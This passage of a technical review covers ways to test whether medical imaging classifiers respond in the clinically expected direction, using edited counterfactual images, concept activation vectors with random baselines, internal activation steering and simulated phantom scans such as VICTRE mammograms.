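The attributes also lack measurements. The panel named them by looking at animations, and such descriptions can be ambiguous even about the direction of a change. The abstract links predicted abnormality to underexposed chest X-rays, while the results section links it to overexposed, darker ones. A tester could avoid this ambiguity by measuring average brightness before and after the edit.

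### Removing a disease but keeping its treatment

Chest drains are a well-known shortcut for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. To test whether a classifier relies on the drain, a tester would like to remove the pneumothorax from an X-ray but leave the drain. However, a generative model tends to remove both, because they usually occur together in its training images.

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses two masks to edit a pneumothorax without changing the chest drain. The "edit" mask covers the pneumothorax, and the model follows the text instruction only there. The "keep" mask covers the drain, where the software restores the original content after every generation step. The rest of the X-ray may change slightly so that no visible border appears around the edited area. The diffusion model was trained on 487,680 chest X-rays.

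The researchers made about 630 X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax, while the real test data contained only 16. They then compared two classifiers, one trained on data in which drains and pneumothorax nearly always occur together, and one that had also learned to outline both.

| Classifier | Accuracy on real X-rays | Accuracy after removal of the pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased data | 93.3% | 17.9% |
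| Trained to outline pneumothorax and drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The biased classifier still detected a pneumothorax in about 82% of the edited images. The better-trained classifier serves as a check on the edits, because it should have failed too if faulty edits had caused the whole drop. It made errors on only about 18% of the images, so faulty edits probably explain at most a small part of the biased classifier's result. This reasoning assumes that faults in the images affect both classifiers about equally.

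A similar experiment removed the signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 X-rays but kept the markings of the hospitals that took them. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 5.5% for a classifier whose positive and negative training images came from different sources, and rose from 74.4% to 76.0% for one whose training images all came from a single source.

However, accuracy and counts of changed labels omit part of the classifier's response. Reporting the change in probability for each pair of images would distinguish a classifier that ignores the pneumothorax from one that uses both the pneumothorax and the drain.

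The two masks work only if the feature to change and the feature to preserve are in different places. This is usually true of a pneumothorax and a drain, but the thickness and texture of the heart muscle are in the same place. Thickening the wall also moves the boundary of the cavity, so the tester can't simply lock the cavity's pixels. Similarly, Pérez-García and colleagues report that they could not use an enlarged heart to test programs that outline the lungs, because the edit would change the correct outline.

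Resolution could also be a problem. RadEdit applies its masks to a compressed image in which each cell represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels. In a UK Biobank heart scan, such a block would be about 14 mm wide, while most heart walls are thinner than that. A tester would have to enlarge the scan first or use a model that works on individual pixels.

### Newer models still make linked changes

Better image quality has not solved the problem of linked changes. Kumar, Kriz and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, to chest X-rays in *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025). Users edit an image by changing its text description. When the researchers removed "cardiomegaly" from the description, the generator also removed the pacemaker but left the other devices, even though the training descriptions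 mentioned only "support devices" and never pacemakers.

When the generator made the heart smaller, it also removed the pacemaker, apparently because it had learned that enlarged hearts and pacemakers occur together. This is a serious fault for a directional test, because either change could cause a fall in the classifier's output.

Kumar and colleagues measured the success of their edits by the absolute change in another classifier's output. By this measure, their generator did better than an earlier one designed around explicit causal relationships, scoring 0.89 against 0.81 for disease. But an absolute change doesn't show direction, so an edit that made the disease look worse instead of better would also count as a success. An edit that removed only a pacemaker might also count as a success if the classifier relies on pacemakers.

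### The checks an edit needs

The tester should therefore measure the edited image rather than rely on the instruction given to the generator. The table applies this to a request to make the heart wall 3 mm thicker in a scan.

| Check | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Was the requested change made? | Wall thickness in the edited scan, preferably with a program that played no part in training the generator |
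| Did anything else change? | LV cavity, right ventricle, body outline, muscle brightness and texture |
| Does redrawing alone matter? | The classifier's output for a version encoded and decoded without any edit |
| Could this be a real heart? | Cardiologists' ratings of edited and real scans in random order, without knowing which are which |

Comparing the edited scan with a plain reconstruction, as well as with the original, can change the estimated response. Suppose the classifier gives 0.40 for the original scan, 0.47 for its plain reconstruction and 0.52 for the version with a thicker wall. The total rise is 0.12, but redrawing the scan accounts for 0.07 of it, which leaves 0.05 for the edit. If the measured thickness increased by only 1 mm instead of the requested 3 mm, the response is 0.05 per millimetre, whereas dividing the total rise by the requested change would give 0.04. The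 plain reconstruction is a useful control, but it does not reproduce blurring that occurs only when a boundary moves.

Kaleta and colleagues checked for unwanted changes with a separate chest X-ray classifier. When they edited X-rays to remove cardiomegaly, the classifier's average score for cardiomegaly fell from 0.82 to 0.26, while its scores for other diseases changed by an average of 0.06. When they added cardiomegaly to healthy X-rays, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.68 and the others changed by 0.07. The edits seem fairly specific, but this check would miss any change that the classifier has no label for, such as the removal of a pacemaker. Measuring the anatomy directly would be more reliable.

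Checking whether an edit moved structures that should have stayed in place can also reveal a poor editing method. Pérez-García and colleagues edited images of healthy lungs to add fluid, then ran a program that outlines the lungs. They scored how well its outlines overlapped with the correct ones, out of 100. The score was 95.5 before editing and 93.9 after editing with RadEdit. It fell to 80.1 after editing with LANCE, a method that relies on text alone, because the borders of the lungs had moved.

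Edited heart MRI videos also need to be checked for consistency between frames. If the classifier takes in 50 frames, the heart wall must be thicker in every frame and still contract normally. A generator that edits each frame separately could make the wall flicker, and a classifier that analyses the frames together might respond to the flicker. Plotting wall thickness across the heartbeat, before and after the edit, would reveal any flicker. The same applies to echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart). None of the studies described here edited either kind of video.

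### Removing lesions from mammograms

In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026) checked their images more thoroughly than most researchers do. They trained a diffusion model only on healthy mammograms, then used it to fill in the marked area around each lesion with healthy-looking tissue, keeping the rest of the mammogram. This method needs no text instruction, and the model cannot reproduce lesions from its training data because the data contained none.

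The researchers compared the edited images with real healthy mammograms using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features a neural network extracts from them. A lower FID means the edited images are more like the real ones. The FID was 10.1 for whole mammograms but 37.7 for the edited areas alone. The second figure is more informative because most of each whole mammogram is unchanged.

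A radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated the realism of 70 edited and 30 real healthy mammograms without knowing which were which. Both groups often scored only 2 or 3 out of 5, and the edited images scored slightly lower. The radiologist also noticed low contrast and cropped tissue in the original dataset, which may explain why even real images received low ratings. In a separate assessment of 100 edited images, six radiologists tended to find the edited area less convincing where a large lesion had been removed. A directional test based on these images would therefore be least reliable for large lesions, which should produce the clearest response.

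The researchers had an original and an edited version of each mammogram but chose not to compare the classifier's predictions for the two. They reasoned that when images are generated, such a comparison is weak evidence of what a classifier has learned. They do not explain this further, but one reason for caution is that a fall in predicted cancer risk could result from either the missing lesion or traces of the generated tissue.

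To make classifiers more sensitive, they added 1,410 edited mammograms, all labelled healthy, to the training data, which makes this problem worse. A classifier trained on them could learn that traces of editing mean "healthy". Its output would then fall after any edit, even if the lesion remained.

To separate these explanations, the tester could make a control edit that redraws an area of the same size in healthy tissue elsewhere in the breast and leaves the lesion in place. Garcia and colleagues were right not to interpret the paired predictions without such a control, but the comparison could be useful with one.

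### Do the images need to look real?

Kelly and colleagues argue against using any generative model to study a classifier, because doing so explains one black box with another. If editing an image changes the prediction, it may be hard to tell whether the change reflects the classifier, how the generator represents a normal image, or a flaw in the editing. Their method instead takes pixel values from areas of other images that the classifier relies on.

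Their comparison supports part of this argument. On brain MRI, a GAN changed the classifier's label for most images, but the edited images differed greatly from the originals and were unusually similar to one another. The GAN seems to have learned one general transformation and applied it to every patient. A diffusion model also changed labels, but it too made much larger edits than their own method.

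The comparison put the generators at a disadvantage. Kelly and colleagues ran both with default settings on a brain dataset of only 110 patients, 80% of them used for training, and they acknowledge that generators usually need far more data. On skin images, the best version of their method changed 67% of labels within a strict limit on visible change, but the generators changed more labels when larger edits were allowed. Their method also depends on a varied collection of diseased images, and they have not yet tested whether clinicians find the results useful.

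The reason to make the images realistic is that a classifier may behave strangely on images unlike any it would process in a clinic. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) criticises methods that cover a feature with preset values, because the resulting images are implausible. For example, a black square over a tumour also adds a shape that was not in the original image. DeGrave and colleagues limited their audit to realistic skin images so that the results would apply to how people use the classifiers. They accept that this leaves unusual images largely untested.

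Realism ratings alone don't show that an image editor works, because it can get high ratings by changing almost nothing. Singla and colleagues compared their GAN with CycleGAN, an older method that translates images from one class to another. The residents rated CycleGAN higher for visual quality, 4.55 against 4.24 out of 5, but it achieved the required change in the cardiomegaly prediction in only 43% of cases, compared with 91% for the GAN. Some residents saw no difference between CycleGAN's original and edited images.

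Generated images can also be plausible but too typical. In *Finetuning of GLIDE stable diffusion model for AI-based text-conditional image synthesis*, a dermatologist diagnosed 89% of generated skin images correctly but only 40% of real ones. The result comes from one person, and the images were entirely synthetic rather than edited photographs, but it suggests that a generator may exaggerate textbook signs of disease. A classifier could pass a directional test on such images and still fail to respond to subtler signs in real patients. *When expertise fails* cites a review that found no standard way to check whether generated medical images are biologically valid, not just plausible to look at.

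The objection that the generator is itself a black box is strongest when the generator learns to change the classifier's prediction. It is weaker when the tester edits the heart wall without using the classifier, because the tester can then measure the finished scan. If the wall is 3 mm thicker and the cavity, texture and brightness are unchanged, how the generator produced the image matters less. Changes that nobody measured could still affect the prediction.

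Repeating the test with a second generator can reduce this uncertainty. DeGrave and colleagues retrained some of their generators and found that the same features changed again, which makes it less likely that the changes came from chance in training. But a generator retrained on the same images would still learn the same links between features, such as the link between enlarged hearts and pacemakers. A second generator trained on scans from another hospital, where different features occur together, would be a stronger check.

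## Measuring sensitivity along clinical directions inside the network

A generator that thickens the heart wall in a scan may also change the muscle's texture or remove a pacemaker. The tester can avoid such side effects by leaving the scan unedited and working with the numbers that the network computes from it. The tester finds the direction in which these numbers move as the wall gets thicker, then calculates whether the disease score rises or falls in that direction. The tester still has to show that the direction represents wall thickness.

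### Activations and gradients

A neural network processes a scan in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. If a layer produces 64 activations, they represent each scan as a point in 64-dimensional space. The remaining layers turn this point into a disease score, usually the log-odds of the disease.

The gradient is a list of how fast the score changes as each activation increases slightly. A concept vector, v, is a direction of length 1 in the same space, along which a measured clinical feature increases. The tester multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results (the dot product). This gives the sensitivity:

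S(x) = ∇h(z) · v

Here z is the list of activations for scan x, h is the part of the network that turns z into the disease score, and ∇h(z) is the gradient.

For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, and the concept vector for wall thickness is (0.8, 0.6). If a patient's gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28. This positive value means the score rises in the direction of a thicker wall. Another patient's gradient might be (0.1, −0.4), which gives a sensitivity of −0.16, a response in the wrong direction. Gradients can differ between patients because most networks are not linear.

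### Directions from two sets of examples

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version of this method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The tester collects images that show a feature and random images for comparison, records the network's activations for both sets, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the images with the feature.

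The TCAV score is the share of images in a class, such as those from patients with hypertension, for which the sensitivity is positive. A score of 0.9 means that moving the activations slightly along the concept vector would raise the disease score for 90% of those images. The TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so a tiny positive value counts as much as a large one.

To check TCAV, the researchers trained four networks on photographs with captions written into the image. The captions were more reliable for some networks than for others. The TCAV scores closely matched how much each network depended on the photograph itself, judged by its accuracy without captions. When 50 people used heat maps to judge whether the photograph or the caption mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time.

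### A sign that counted towards the wrong grade

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for an irrelevant one.

For grade 1, the mildest form, the results partly conflicted with medical knowledge. Microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels, had a high score, as expected. But HMA, a category of aneurysms that indicates a higher grade and should therefore count against grade 1, also had a high score. The model often graded grade 1 cases as grade 2, so it seems to have confused the two grades. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted to make the model give HMA less weight for grade 1.

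Signs of retinopathy often occur together, which makes it hard to find a separate direction for each. In one dataset used in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (Storås and Sundgaard, 2024), 1,424 of 1,842 images showed microaneurysms and 1,456 showed haemorrhages, so at least 1,038 showed both. To separate the signs, Storås and Sundgaard balanced the other findings between the images with and without each sign.

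The results mostly agreed with the grading criteria. Microaneurysms ranked highest for grade 1, and new blood vessels ranked highest for grade 4. The exception was grade 2, where the top sign was a type of abnormal small vessel that doctors associate mainly with grade 3. Several grade 2 images did contain such vessels, so the model may have learned this association from its training data. It also graded several grade 3 images as grade 2.

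### Directions from a measurement

Wall thickness is measured in millimetres, so dividing scans into "thick" and "thin" discards information. In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) instead fit a linear regression that predicts a continuous measurement from the activations. The concept vector is the direction in which the predicted measurement increases fastest.

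They also propose a relevance score that takes account of the size and consistency of the sensitivities:

Br = R² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

R² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains. Suppose R² is 0.5 for one feature and the sensitivities for three images are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Their mean is 0.04 and their standard deviation is 0.02, so Br is 0.5 × (0.04 / 0.02) = 1. For a second feature with an R² of 0.8 and sensitivities of −0.03, −0.05 and −0.07, Br is 0.8 × (−0.05 / 0.02) = −2. The researchers then divide all the scores by the largest absolute value, which gives 0.5 and −1. A final score of −1 therefore means only that the feature had the strongest effect of those tested and that this effect was negative.

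Graziani and colleagues tested a network that detects tumours in small images of breast lymph node tissue with about 92% accuracy. They used 300 images with outlined cell nuclei to find the concept vectors and another 300 to measure the sensitivities. Contrast, a measure of how sharply brightness varies within the nuclei, had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. Correlation, a texture measure that is high when neighbouring pixels vary together, had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1. The network's output therefore moved towards "tumour" as contrast increased and away from it as correlation increased.

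Two measures of the nuclei's shape had Br scores near zero. The regression for one of them, the Euler number, varied so much in quality between runs that the vector may have been a random direction. A statistical test of the Euler number's TCAV scores still gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 1.0 for its Br scores.

The researchers consider the texture results consistent with pathologists' grading system, in which unusually dark nuclei are a warning sign. The match is loose because neither contrast nor correlation measures darkness. Nucleus size would be a better directional test because pathologists give larger nuclei a higher grade.

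A high R² can also mislead. A regression with more activations than images can fit even random measurements perfectly, so testers should calculate R² on images not used to fit the regression.

### Coronary disease in heart MRI

In *Global and Local Interpretability for Cardiac MRI Classification*, Clough, Oksuz and colleagues (2019) used concept vectors to examine a model that detects coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart muscle. The model receives outlines of the heart's structures, for three slices and 50 frames of a heartbeat, instead of the scan itself, so it can't rely on muscle texture or body fat. Heart size may still reveal a patient's sex.

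The researchers used data from 10,816 UK Biobank participants, 778 of whom had the disease. The model had an AUROC of 0.78 on 500 test patients. To find each concept vector, they took 5,000 other people without the disease and trained a linear classifier to separate the 1,000 with the highest values of a measurement from the 1,000 with the lowest. They then calculated the sensitivity for every test patient.

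| Sign of poor heart function | Patients with the expected positive sign | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Low peak filling rate | 99.6% | 0.156 |
| Low peak ejection rate | 88.8% | 0.077 |
| Low ejection fraction | 78.2% | 0.042 |
| Uneven wall thickening | 63.4% | 0.016 |
| Low atrial peak filling rate | 58.2% | 0.005 |

The peak filling and ejection rates are the fastest rates at which the left ventricle fills and empties. The atrial filling rate is the rate during the last part of filling, when the atrium contracts. The ejection fraction is the share of the ventricle's blood that leaves with each beat.

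"Uneven wall thickening" measures how much the wall's thickening during contraction varies between six segments in each slice, not how thick the wall is. A large variation can mean that part of the muscle is contracting poorly. A heart with a wall 13 mm thick all round could have no variation, so the result doesn't show how the model responds to a thick wall.

The model also includes a decoder that redraws the heart outlines. When Clough and colleagues moved one patient's scan along the vector for a low ejection rate, the left ventricle's contraction visibly changed. This is a useful check that the vector roughly represents a low ejection rate, but measuring the rate in many decoded sequences would be a stronger one.

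### Why 63.4% cannot simply be compared with 50%

Uneven wall thickening had a positive sensitivity in 317 of the 500 test patients. These results are not independent, because they all depend on the same network and the same concept vector. The count therefore can't be treated like 500 independent coin tosses, where 317 heads would be six standard deviations above the expected 250 and practically impossible by chance.

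In two of the networks in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), only averaging and a linear step follow the last layer, so the gradient at that layer is the same for every image. The score, which is the percentage of images with positive sensitivity, is therefore either 0% or 100% for any concept vector, even a random one, although the scores of random vectors may average 50% over many runs.

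In earlier layers, gradients differ between patients but usually have a part in common. Suppose each patient's gradient is the sum of a part shared by everyone and an individual part that varies at random in all directions. If the two parts are equally large, a random direction is equally likely to get any score between 0% and 100%. If the shared part is larger, scores near 0% or 100% are more common. For each of three heart features, the table gives the proportion of random directions that would score at least as high.

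| Score | Shared part as large as the individual part | Shared part twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 63.4% (uneven wall thickening) | 37% | 43% |
| 78.2% (low ejection fraction) | 22% | 35% |
| 99.6% (low peak filling rate) | 0.4% | 9% |

These figures are illustrative because Clough and colleagues do not report how similar the gradients were or what scores random directions received. In both cases, 63.4% would be unremarkable, while 99.6% could be strong or only moderate evidence.

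All five features had the expected sign in most patients. Five independent features would do so by chance only about 3% of the time, but these five are closely related because four of them come from the same curve of blood volume over time.

### Building a baseline from random directions

Even a meaningless set of images produces a concept vector, so Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with new random images, and used a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5.

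The t-test is too lenient because each run uses the same images of the feature, so the 500 vectors are similar. If the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average is more than six standard errors from 0.5, yet a single random direction could easily score 0.53. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports that the t-test wrongly accepted 100% of the meaningless concepts in its comparison.

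Its alternative, a permutation test, wrongly accepted none. The tester shuffles the "high" and "low" labels among the example images, so that the labels no longer mean anything, and finds a new concept vector. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores that random directions produce in this network.

For uneven wall thickening, the tester would shuffle the labels of the 2,000 example hearts 1,000 times, compute a vector from each shuffle, and score each vector on the 500 test patients. If 300 of these vectors score at least 63.4%, the original result is no evidence of a response, but chance is an unlikely explanation if only five do.

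Some researchers compare the scores with those of vectors that separate one random set of images from another. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) notes that these random-vector scores often average very close to 0.5 (50%). Judging whether 63.4% is unusual also requires knowing the range of the individual random-vector scores.

### When a vector mixes several features

A random baseline can show that a direction is more than noise, but it can't show that the direction represents only the intended feature. If most people with thick heart walls are men, a vector that separates thick walls from thin ones will partly point from women to men. The sensitivity could then be positive because the model responds to sex.

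*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all the example images from one class, so that signs of the disease do not become part of the vector. Clough and colleagues did this by using only people without coronary disease. But they do not report matching the groups with high and low values for sex or body size, which can differ between the groups even among healthy people.

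Even with well-matched examples, a linear classifier or regression can find the wrong direction. Suppose activation A equals wall thickness plus image brightness, activation B equals brightness alone, and thickness and brightness are unrelated. Thickness then equals A − B, so the regression vector points along (1, −1). If the disease score is A + 2B, its gradient is (1, 2).

Thickening the wall by one unit raises A by 1 and leaves B unchanged, so the disease score rises by 1. But the dot product of the score's gradient, (1, 2), and the regression vector, (1, −1), is −1, which suggests that the score falls. The regression vector predicts thickness well from the activations because it subtracts the brightness, but the activations move in a different direction, (1, 0), when the wall thickens.

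*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) addresses this problem with pattern-based vectors, which follow how the activations change with the feature. In the example, this vector is (1, 0) and gives the correct sign. In a test with a concept that should have had no influence, the pattern-based vectors gave the ideal TCAV score of 0.5 in all three networks, while the classifier-based vectors gave it in only one.

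Pattern-based vectors are more vulnerable to correlated features, though. If image brightness tends to fall by half a unit for each unit of wall thickness, the pattern becomes (0.5, −0.5) and the sign is wrong again. Anyone testing a hypertension model should therefore use a pattern-based vector and match the example patients for sex, body size and image brightness.

### Choosing the examples, the layer and the step

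The direction also depends on which images the tester uses. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) derived vectors for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, from batches of 500 chest X-rays. Vectors from different batches of one dataset had an average similarity of only about 0.27, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Averaging several vectors raised the similarity to 0.97. But the averaged vectors from two datasets had a similarity of only 0.41, so a vector found at one hospital may not suit scans from another.

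Using more images does not always make the TCAV score stable. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV* that when a feature has almost no influence, the sensitivities lie near zero and tiny changes in the vector can reverse their signs. They replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one, in which a sensitivity close to zero counts as about one half. They also recommend using all the examples to find one accurate vector instead of dividing them among many less accurate ones.

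The choice of layer can also change the result. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues found that linear classifiers could recognise colours in every layer but recognised objects and people better in later ones. *Explaining Explainability* warns that vectors for the same concept can conflict between layers. If a tester tries ten layers and reports only the one with the expected sign, even a random direction will often appear to pass. The tester should either choose the layer in advance, based on how well it represents the measurement, or report every layer.

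A gradient describes only the effect of a very small step, so it always gives equal and opposite effects for a small increase and a small decrease in wall thickness. A good hypertension model should respond much more when a normal wall thickens than when it thins, and the gradient at the starting thickness may be a poor guide to the effect of an extra 3 mm. To measure the effect of a larger step, the tester has to change the activations and run the rest of the network.

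### Changing internal features and observing the output

*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes such an experiment on a model that writes radiology reports. Researchers at Harrison.ai identified directions for 17 findings in chest X-rays and 24 in bone and joint images. In images without a given finding, they added or subtracted its direction inside the network and recorded the change in the score for the first part of the finding's name. A step of 1 was as long as the average activation vector.

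| Finding | Step of −1 | Step of +1 | Step of +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | −2.18 | +5.86 | +7.61 |
| Cardiomegaly | −4.32 | +1.36 | +1.39 |
| Pneumonia | −3.82 | +1.09 | −0.57 |
| Atelectasis | −4.44 | −7.44 | −7.63 |

Eight of the 17 chest findings and 11 of the 24 others responded as expected: the score fell after subtraction and rose after both additions. For atelectasis, steps in opposite directions both lowered the score, which could not have been predicted from a gradient.

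Subtraction lowered the score for all 41 findings. The company takes this as evidence that the model uses these directions, but such large steps might disrupt the network enough to make any specific medical term less likely. Steps of the same length in random directions would show how much of the fall is due to disruption, but the company reports no such control. The 19 findings that responded in both directions are harder to explain by disruption.

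The directions also overlap. Those for atelectasis and consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung) had a similarity of 0.77, so a step along one is also a large step along the other. If a step along the cardiomegaly direction raises the score for the word "cardiomegaly", that shows that the model links the direction to its name. A directional test would also check whether the same step raises the score for a related disease, such as heart failure.

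Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will represent one recognisable thing. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) turned 2,048 activations of a mammography model into 16,384 such features. Keeping only about ten features often preserved nearly all of the model's AUROC, while switching off more than ten of the most important ones sharply reduced it.

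This experiment changes internal features and observes the output, but a lower AUROC does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the predicted probability. Nakka also found a feature that responded to the background and was active whether or not the breast contained suspicious calcium deposits. Increasing one feature at a time and recording the change in probability would make the experiment a directional test.

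*SCALE* (2026) also changes internal features, here for microscope slides of cancer tissue. For each feature, the researchers took the ten image tiles that activated it most strongly, averaged their complete lists of feature values, and used the average as the target for their changes. They reasoned that a visible tissue pattern may depend on several features at once. This is sensible, but changing several features together makes it harder to attribute a change in the output to any one of them.

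*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured sensitivity with gradients, without changing any activations, and checked some of the findings by editing images. Another model scored how well each image matched each of thousands of words, and regressions on these scores produced the concept vectors. In simple drawings where the researchers had made a feature misleading, the gradient method found the correct sign of the feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that used only correlations between features and outputs. The gradient method failed for positional features, such as left or right.

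When OpenFlamingo, a multimodal language model, classified skin lesions, two of the concepts that raised its predicted probability of cancer were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (spots of bleeding under the skin). The images that activated these concepts most strongly showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. The concept names came from a labelling model, so only inspecting the images revealed that OpenFlamingo was using the ink as a shortcut.

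The gradients suggested that the ink mattered for both lighter and darker skin when the model received only a question, but only for darker skin when the prompt also contained example cases. When Janizek and colleagues added coloured dots to generated images of plain skin, the predictions changed in the same pattern.

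## Simulated images in which the true feature is known

In a simulation, the tester sets the thickness of the heart wall in a digital body, and a computer then calculates the image a scanner would produce. The tester therefore knows the true thickness, and the rest of the body stays the same unless the tester changes it. With a real or edited scan, someone has to measure the wall in the finished image, and the measurement is never exact.

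### How a simulated scan is made

A digital body, or phantom, is a three-dimensional map of tissues. *Objective Task-based Evaluation of Quantitative Medical Imaging Methods* (2025) describes virtual imaging trials, in which phantoms replace patients and a program that models the physics of imaging replaces the scanner. One phantom, XCAT, represents the heart and torso.

The best-developed example is mammography. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use open-source software called VICTRE, which works in four steps:

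1. It generates a breast with a chosen shape, size and proportion of glandular tissue.
2. It calculates how the breast deforms when the machine compresses it, treating glandular tissue as three times as stiff as fat.
3. It inserts a mass of a chosen size and density into some of the breasts.
4. It follows individual X-ray photons along random paths through the tissue to the detector, then adds electronic noise.

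The radiation dose is proportional to the number of photons. Random noise, relative to the signal, is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so cutting the dose to 20% makes the image about 2.2 times as noisy.

Unlike a learned image generator, this software does not learn associations between features from patients' scans, so making a mass denser can't remove a pacemaker or change the skin.

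### Varying masses in simulated mammograms

In *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*, Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023) used VICTRE to create M-SYNTH, a set of about 45,000 mammograms of 1,200 digital breasts. Half of the breasts contain a mass. They trained networks to detect the masses and measured AUROC as they varied four settings.

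| Setting | Values | Expected effect on detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of the mass | 5, 7 or 9 mm | larger is easier | as expected |
| Density of the mass, relative to glandular tissue | 1.0, 1.06 or 1.1 | denser is easier | as expected |
| Breast density | four levels, from fatty to dense | denser is harder | as expected in most cases |
| Radiation dose | 20 to 100% of the recommended dose | lower is harder | little effect |

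Breast density matters because glandular tissue and masses both look white in a mammogram, so the tissue can hide a mass. The effect of dose is unclear. Sizikova and colleagues write in the abstract that performance drops as exposure decreases but was highest below the recommended dose. In the results section, they report that dose had minimal impact.

The effect of breast density is also less isolated than the effects of the mass, because the researchers made denser breasts smaller to match the population. After compression, the dense breasts were 3.5 cm thick and the fatty ones 6 cm. A thinner breast has less overlapping tissue, which should make a mass easier to find, so the difference in size probably hides part of the effect of density. Simulating dense and fatty breasts of the same size would separate the two effects.

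Each test used only 50 images, about 25 of them with a mass, so an AUROC of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.96. Comparisons between settings are somewhat more precise than this interval suggests because the same digital breasts appear in each setting.

In this case, the AUROC is almost a directional test. If the network and the mass-free images stay the same, the AUROC can rise only if the output rises for at least some images with a mass, but it doesn't show how many outputs fell. M-SYNTH contains the same breast with masses of different sizes, so a tester could subtract the outputs for each breast and calculate a violation rate.

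*T-SYNTH* (Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 9,000 pairs of ordinary mammograms and tomosynthesis scans, which combine X-rays from several angles. The networks had to locate each mass rather than just report that one was present. Detection was again better when masses were larger or denser and when breasts were less dense.

### Dose-response curves

Simulation can change a feature in many small steps, so the tester can plot the model's output against the feature's true value. This gives a dose-response curve like those used in drug research, with heart wall thickness in millimetres as the dose. The outputs below are invented and are for one digital heart.

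| Wall thickness | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 9 mm | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 10 mm | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 11 mm | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 12 mm | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 13 mm | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 14 mm | 0.55 | 0.31 |

Both models would pass a test based on a single edit from 9 to 12 mm, since their outputs rise by 0.16 and 0.14. But the full curve shows that Model B's output falls with every millimetre above 11.

A simulator can change a feature of one heart in exact steps, which comparing real patients, swapping hearts between scans or using a learned generator can't do. It can also make changes much smaller than a pixel by calculating the image from a finer map of the body.

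The tester can choose the tolerance by scanning the same digital heart repeatedly with fresh noise. If the model's output varies between 0.42 and 0.44 across these scans, a fall of 0.01 between two thicknesses is within the variation caused by noise.

A curve can also show how large a change must be before a method detects it. *Towards individualized cortical thickness assessment for clinical routine* compared four methods for detecting thinning of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The researchers reduced the measured thickness of 113 people's cortices in 1% steps and found the reduction at which each method flagged 80% of the affected places. They altered the thickness measurements rather than the scans, so the comparison leaves out errors in reading the images.

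### Simulated disease in real scans

A tester can also add a simulated change to a real scan. In *Evaluation of pseudo-healthy image reconstruction for anomaly detection with deep generative models*, Hassanaly, Brianceau and colleagues (2024) used brain PET scans from 60 healthy people, which show how much sugar the tissue uses. They lowered the signal by 5 to 70% in regions that Alzheimer's disease affects and blurred the edges to avoid a sharp border. They were testing a network that redraws a scan as it would look without disease, but the same images could also test an Alzheimer's classifier, whose output should rise as the signal is lowered further.

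*Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) inserted three to five whole artificial lesions in real brain MRI slices and controlled how white the lesions looked.

These images keep the anatomy and noise of a real scan, so they probably resemble a model's training data more closely than fully simulated images do. However, the tester knows the exact change but not the exact starting value, and the alteration can leave traces, as any edit can.

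Simulated tissue loss must also affect the right tissue. One simple method shrinks the whole image, but *Minimum detectable spinal cord atrophy with automatic segmentation* notes that this shrinks the bones and muscles around the spinal cord too. Mechanical models are more realistic. In *Region-dependent mechanical parameters in simulating cerebral atrophy*, the fluid around the simulated brain expands as the tissue shrinks, as it does in patients.

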